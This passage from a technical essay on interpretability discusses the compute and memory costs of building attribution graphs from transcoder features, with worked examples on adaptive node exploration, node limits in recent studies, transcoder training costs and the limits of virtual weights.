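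This shortcut doesn't work for unsigned influence. Feature f3 receives 6 from f1 and −4 from f2. The stream carries only their sum, 2, but to compute the unsigned shares, we need the sum of their absolute values, 10, which we can't recover from 2. We therefore have to compute the individual edges for unsigned scores, which takes a backward pass per node.

Building an attribution graph takes one backward pass per feature, which is about as much computation as ablating every active feature in turn. Hanna and colleagues note that ablation takes one forward pass per feature, and they consider this computationally demanding even for small models. Ablation measures each feature's effect in the real model, including changes in gates and, if we allow them, in attention. It may therefore be the better use of the same number of passes for someone who only wants to rank features by their effect on the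 output. The graph's advantage is that it also shows how the features affect one another.

### Memory and prompt length

Memory becomes a problem before arithmetic does. With four bytes per entry, a dense matrix over the features of Claude 3.5 Haiku would take:

| Features included | Nodes | Matrix size | n³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active on 20 tokens | 4,700 | 88 MB | 1.0 × 10^11 |
| Active on 1,000 tokens | 235,000 | 221 GB | 1.3 × 10^16 |
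| Whole dictionary | 30 million | 3.6 petabytes | 2.7 × 10^22 |

These figures leave out embeddings, error nodes and logits. Storing only the possible edges would cut the middle matrix to about 55 GB plus indices, still more than many GPUs can hold. Inverting it would require room for a second matrix, because the inverse has about as many nonzero entries as there are connected pairs of nodes.

We can compute node scores without storing the matrix. If we process the targets from the last layer to the first, each node's influence is final by the time we reach it, because we have already processed every node it feeds. We then run the node's backward pass, divide the absolute values of its incoming edges by their sum, give each source its share of the node's influence, and discard the edges. In the example, y gives 0.6 to f2 and 0.4 to f3. Then f3 gives 0.24 to f1 and 0.16 to f2, which brings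 f2 to its final score of 0.76 before we process it.

For 1,000 tokens, the scores themselves take less than 1 MB. We could then recompute the edges for the few nodes that remain after pruning. This would save only memory, because the first pass over the graph would still need 235,000 backward passes, which would take six and a half hours even at a tenth of a second each. For long prompts, we have to leave most nodes unexplored.

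### Exploring only the most influential nodes

Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build the graph adaptively. They start from the logits and keep a list of the feature nodes found so far. At each step they compute influence in the partial graph, choose the most influential unexplored nodes, and run backward passes from those. They stop after a set number of nodes. They count unexplored nodes as errors, since nothing in the partial graph explains their activations.

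In the six-node example, the scores change as follows if we explore one feature at a time:

| Explored so far | f2 | f3 | f1 | e | r | Walks that end at an unexplored node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| y, f2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| y, f2, f3 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| y, f2, f3, f1 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0 |

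One backward pass finds all the edges into a node, so the shares of explored nodes are already correct. Further exploration can only add routes, which means the scores can only rise. The last column gives the most that any score can still rise. For example, after we explore y and f2, no score can rise by more than 0.40. This limit is a better stopping criterion than a fixed number of nodes because it bounds the error on the given prompt.

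Early stopping biases the graph against features that act through long paths. If we stop after f2, feature f1 doesn't appear, although removing it lowers y by 2. The algorithm is especially likely to miss a feature in an early layer that acts through many later features with little influence each, because it has to explore those later features before it can count the early feature's influence through them.

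Stopping early also lowers the replacement score, the share of walks that end at an embedding. After f2 it is 0.45, while the true value is 0.81. If a study uses the same node limit for short and long prompts, the long ones will seem less well explained even if the transcoder works equally well on both. Dropping the unexplored nodes and rescaling the rest would hide the problem. With f3 gone, every walk would go through f2, and the score would be 0.75. This happens to be closer to the true value here, but rescaling assumes that walks through f3 end at embeddings as often as walks through f2. Counting unexplored nodes as errors instead gives a guaranteed lower bound on the true score.

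Mazur and colleagues use a version of this procedure because a single image involves 1,024 image positions and 512 text positions. They estimate that a full graph for a late-layer feature would need on the order of 10,000 backward passes, not counting those needed to trace the sources of its sources. At the pace of their current graphs, these passes would take almost seven hours. They limit each graph to 1,000 passes, 50 per round.

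They choose which nodes to explore by a slightly different score, which multiplies a node's absolute direct effect on each explored target by that target's influence. Ameisen and colleagues would use the node's share of the target's input instead of its absolute direct effect, and this difference can change the order of exploration. Suppose two nodes each supply half the input of a different target, and the targets are equally influential. Both nodes have the same unsigned influence, but if the first target's inputs sum to 100 and the second's to 10, the node that feeds the first gets ten times the priority.

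When the budget runs out, Mazur and colleagues combine the unexplored features into "truncation errors", one for each layer, stream and position. They store these separately from the transcoders' errors, so a reader can tell whether a graph has large truncation errors because the budget was too small, or large transcoder errors that more exploration wouldn't reduce.

Using more passes improves the ranking of features only slightly. The rank correlation with ablation effects mentioned earlier was 0.66 for graphs built with 500 passes and 0.69 for graphs built with 1,500, while the pruned graph roughly doubled, from 317 nodes to 652. But the test covered only pairs among the 30 most influential features in each graph, so it couldn't show whether the graphs built with fewer passes had missed important features.

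### Node limits in recent studies

Most users set a fixed limit on the number of feature nodes. Hanna and Ameisen used 7,500, the default in *circuit-tracer*, because they considered the remaining nodes unlikely to matter and larger graphs are hard to fit in memory. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) keeps the 4,096 most influential features and then prunes the graph to retain 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

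*CodeCircuit* (2026) uses attribution graphs to judge whether code written by a model is correct. It allows up to 8,192 feature nodes on a two-billion-parameter Gemma model and skips prompts longer than 550 characters, about the length of a paragraph. Most real programming tasks involve much more text.

With a hundred active features per token, a limit of 7,500 nodes would cover every feature on a 75-token prompt but only 7.5% of them on a 1,000-token prompt. The limit may still keep most of the influence if a few features carry most of it. We can't tell from a later pruning step that keeps 80% of the influence, because that 80% is measured only over the nodes that remain, and their share of the original influence is unknown.

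### Models and hardware

The transcoders must also fit in memory, and they can be far larger than the model they are used to explain. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents software for training cross-layer transcoders and applies it to Llama-3.2-1B, which has about one billion parameters and 16 layers. The transcoder has 65,536 features per layer. Each feature has one vector of 2,048 numbers for reading from the residual stream and another for every layer it writes to. These vectors contain about 20 billion parameters in total, 90% of them in the writing vectors, called decoders.

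Most decoders are irrelevant to any given prompt. If a prompt has 4,700 active features spread evenly over the 16 layers, their decoders take about 160 MB at two bytes per number, while the full set takes more than 36 GB. *circuit-tracer* therefore leaves the decoders on disk by default and loads them onto the GPU only when needed. Hanna and colleagues report that the model with its transcoders then uses about as much memory as the model alone.

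They tested the library on models of up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open-source work had stopped at 2 billion. For Gemma-2 2B, they recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory, which the free tier of Google Colab provides. For larger models, they recommend up to 40 GB. More memory allows larger batches, which makes attribution faster. The whole model must fit on one GPU.

Later documentation lists transcoders for larger models, including a cross-layer set for GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer sets for Gemma-3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The Gemma-3 sets require an alternative, still experimental version of the code that is slower and uses memory less efficiently. Model size has therefore been less of an obstacle than prompt length. A larger model increases the computation in each backward pass, but a longer prompt also increases the number of passes and the size of the matrix.

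Another way to handle larger models is to trace neurons instead of transcoder features. Arora and colleagues rewrote their neuron-tracing code to combine backward passes, process several prompts on one GPU, and split a dataset across GPUs. They report that the code can now handle models that need more than one GPU. Their method computes signed scores in a single backward pass, so it needs edges only between the neurons it keeps and avoids most of the passes that unsigned influence would require.

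### The fixed price of training

Before anyone can trace a graph of features, someone has to train the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate the cost for cross-layer transcoders on two Gemma 2 models, assuming that the GPUs reach 50% of their maximum speed:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10^20 | about 210 |
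| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10^21 | about 3,844 |

The larger model has about four times as many parameters, but its transcoder takes 18 times as much compute to train. The transcoder has more features, each with longer vectors and more layers to write to, and it trains on three times as much text.

The training run of Draye and colleagues suggests that training can take more GPU time than estimated. They trained their transcoder for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours with eight H100s, or 136 GPU hours. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, this should take about 3.7 × 10^19 operations, or 20 GPU hours at the speed that Ameisen and colleagues assume. The run took almost seven times as many GPU hours, even though the software skips inactive features in part of the calculation once few enough are active.

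A cross-layer transcoder is trained on the inputs and outputs of every MLP in the model. Saving these in advance is faster than recomputing them each time, but for the 300 million tokens they would have filled about 20 terabytes. Draye and colleagues reduced this to around 4 terabytes by rounding the numbers to eight bits and compressing them, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored values.

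Per-layer transcoders need less compute than cross-layer transcoders with the same number of features, because each feature writes to only one layer. But they need more features to perform as well. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for the same training compute, cross-layer transcoders performed as well as per-layer transcoders or better, depending on the measure.

Transcoders need to be trained only once, and anyone can then use them on any number of prompts. For comparison, Mazur and colleagues would need 210 hours to produce 315 of their graphs. A group that wants to study only a few prompts will do better with transcoders that others have released.

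### Weights that hold for every prompt

Each graph so far describes a single prompt. It would be more useful to sum the paths once, over all features in the dictionary, and get influences that hold for every prompt. A matrix over 30 million features would take up 3.6 petabytes, but we can avoid storing it, so storage is not the main obstacle.

Part of the connection between two features is the same on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call it a virtual weight:

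V[t, s] = enc_t · Σ_l dec_s,l,

where the sum covers the layers that s writes to before t reads. It measures what t would read directly from the residual stream per unit of s. Since each weight is a dot product of vectors we already have, we can multiply by V through the residual stream, as in the single backward pass above. With one reading and one writing vector of 2,000 numbers per feature, 30 million features take 480 GB. Cross-layer features have more writing vectors and would take several times as much, but that is still far from 3.6 petabytes.

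We could therefore compute (I − V)^-1 − I for a chosen output, and the series would end because features still feed only later layers, but the result wouldn't describe the model on any prompt. A path contributes only if every feature along it is active, and only about one in 128,000 of the 30 million features is active at a typical token. Nearly all the paths in the sum would run through inactive features.

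Virtual weights also leave out the connections that run through attention heads, which change with the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suggest computing a separate set of weights for each head, but point out that this wouldn't include routes through several heads in succession. It also wouldn't show when and where each head attends.

Even a single virtual weight can be misleading. Millions of features share a residual stream with only thousands of dimensions, so their vectors must overlap, and unrelated features can have large weights between them. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. In one example, a feature that promotes the names of games had many of its strongest connections to features with no clear relation to games.

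To measure how often virtual weights link features that are never active together, the researchers sampled 1,000 features, computed all their incoming and outgoing virtual weights, and checked which pairs were ever active on the same token across about 150 million tokens. Even among the most extreme positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion linked features that never fired together. Some of those pairs may fire together on text outside the sample, so the researchers treat the result as only suggestive.

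One remedy is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

E[a_t × a_s] / E[a_t] × V[t, s],

where E is the average over many tokens. If two features never fire together, their weight becomes zero. Many more of the game feature's strongest connections then made sense. But the correction depends heavily on how often features fire together, and some connections with tiny virtual weights end up near the top. It also misses inhibition. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and the correction removes the very weight that explains why.

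Averages cause a further problem when we multiply them along paths. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of text. Feature s is active only on the first kind, t only on the second, and m on both. Each has an activation of 1 when active. Let the virtual weights from s to m and from m to t be 1. The corrected weights are 0.5 for s → m and 1 for m → t, so the path has a strength of 0.5. But s and t are never active on the same text, so the path never carries any influence. Each corrected weight is a fair average for its own edge, but multiplying them treats both connections as if they were in use at the same time.

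Restricting the set of features works better than averaging over everything. Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features that were active when the model added two numbers below 100. For the 18-layer model, this left 2,931 features, few enough for a full matrix of 34 MB. Most of the connections made sense. Features that detect the numbers being added feed into features that act as lookup tables, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these feed into features for the sum. Since the prompts all have the same form, features that are active on them are much more likely to work together than features picked from the whole dictionary. The weights still cover only the direct route through the residual stream, so they don't show how the numbers reach the position where the model adds them.
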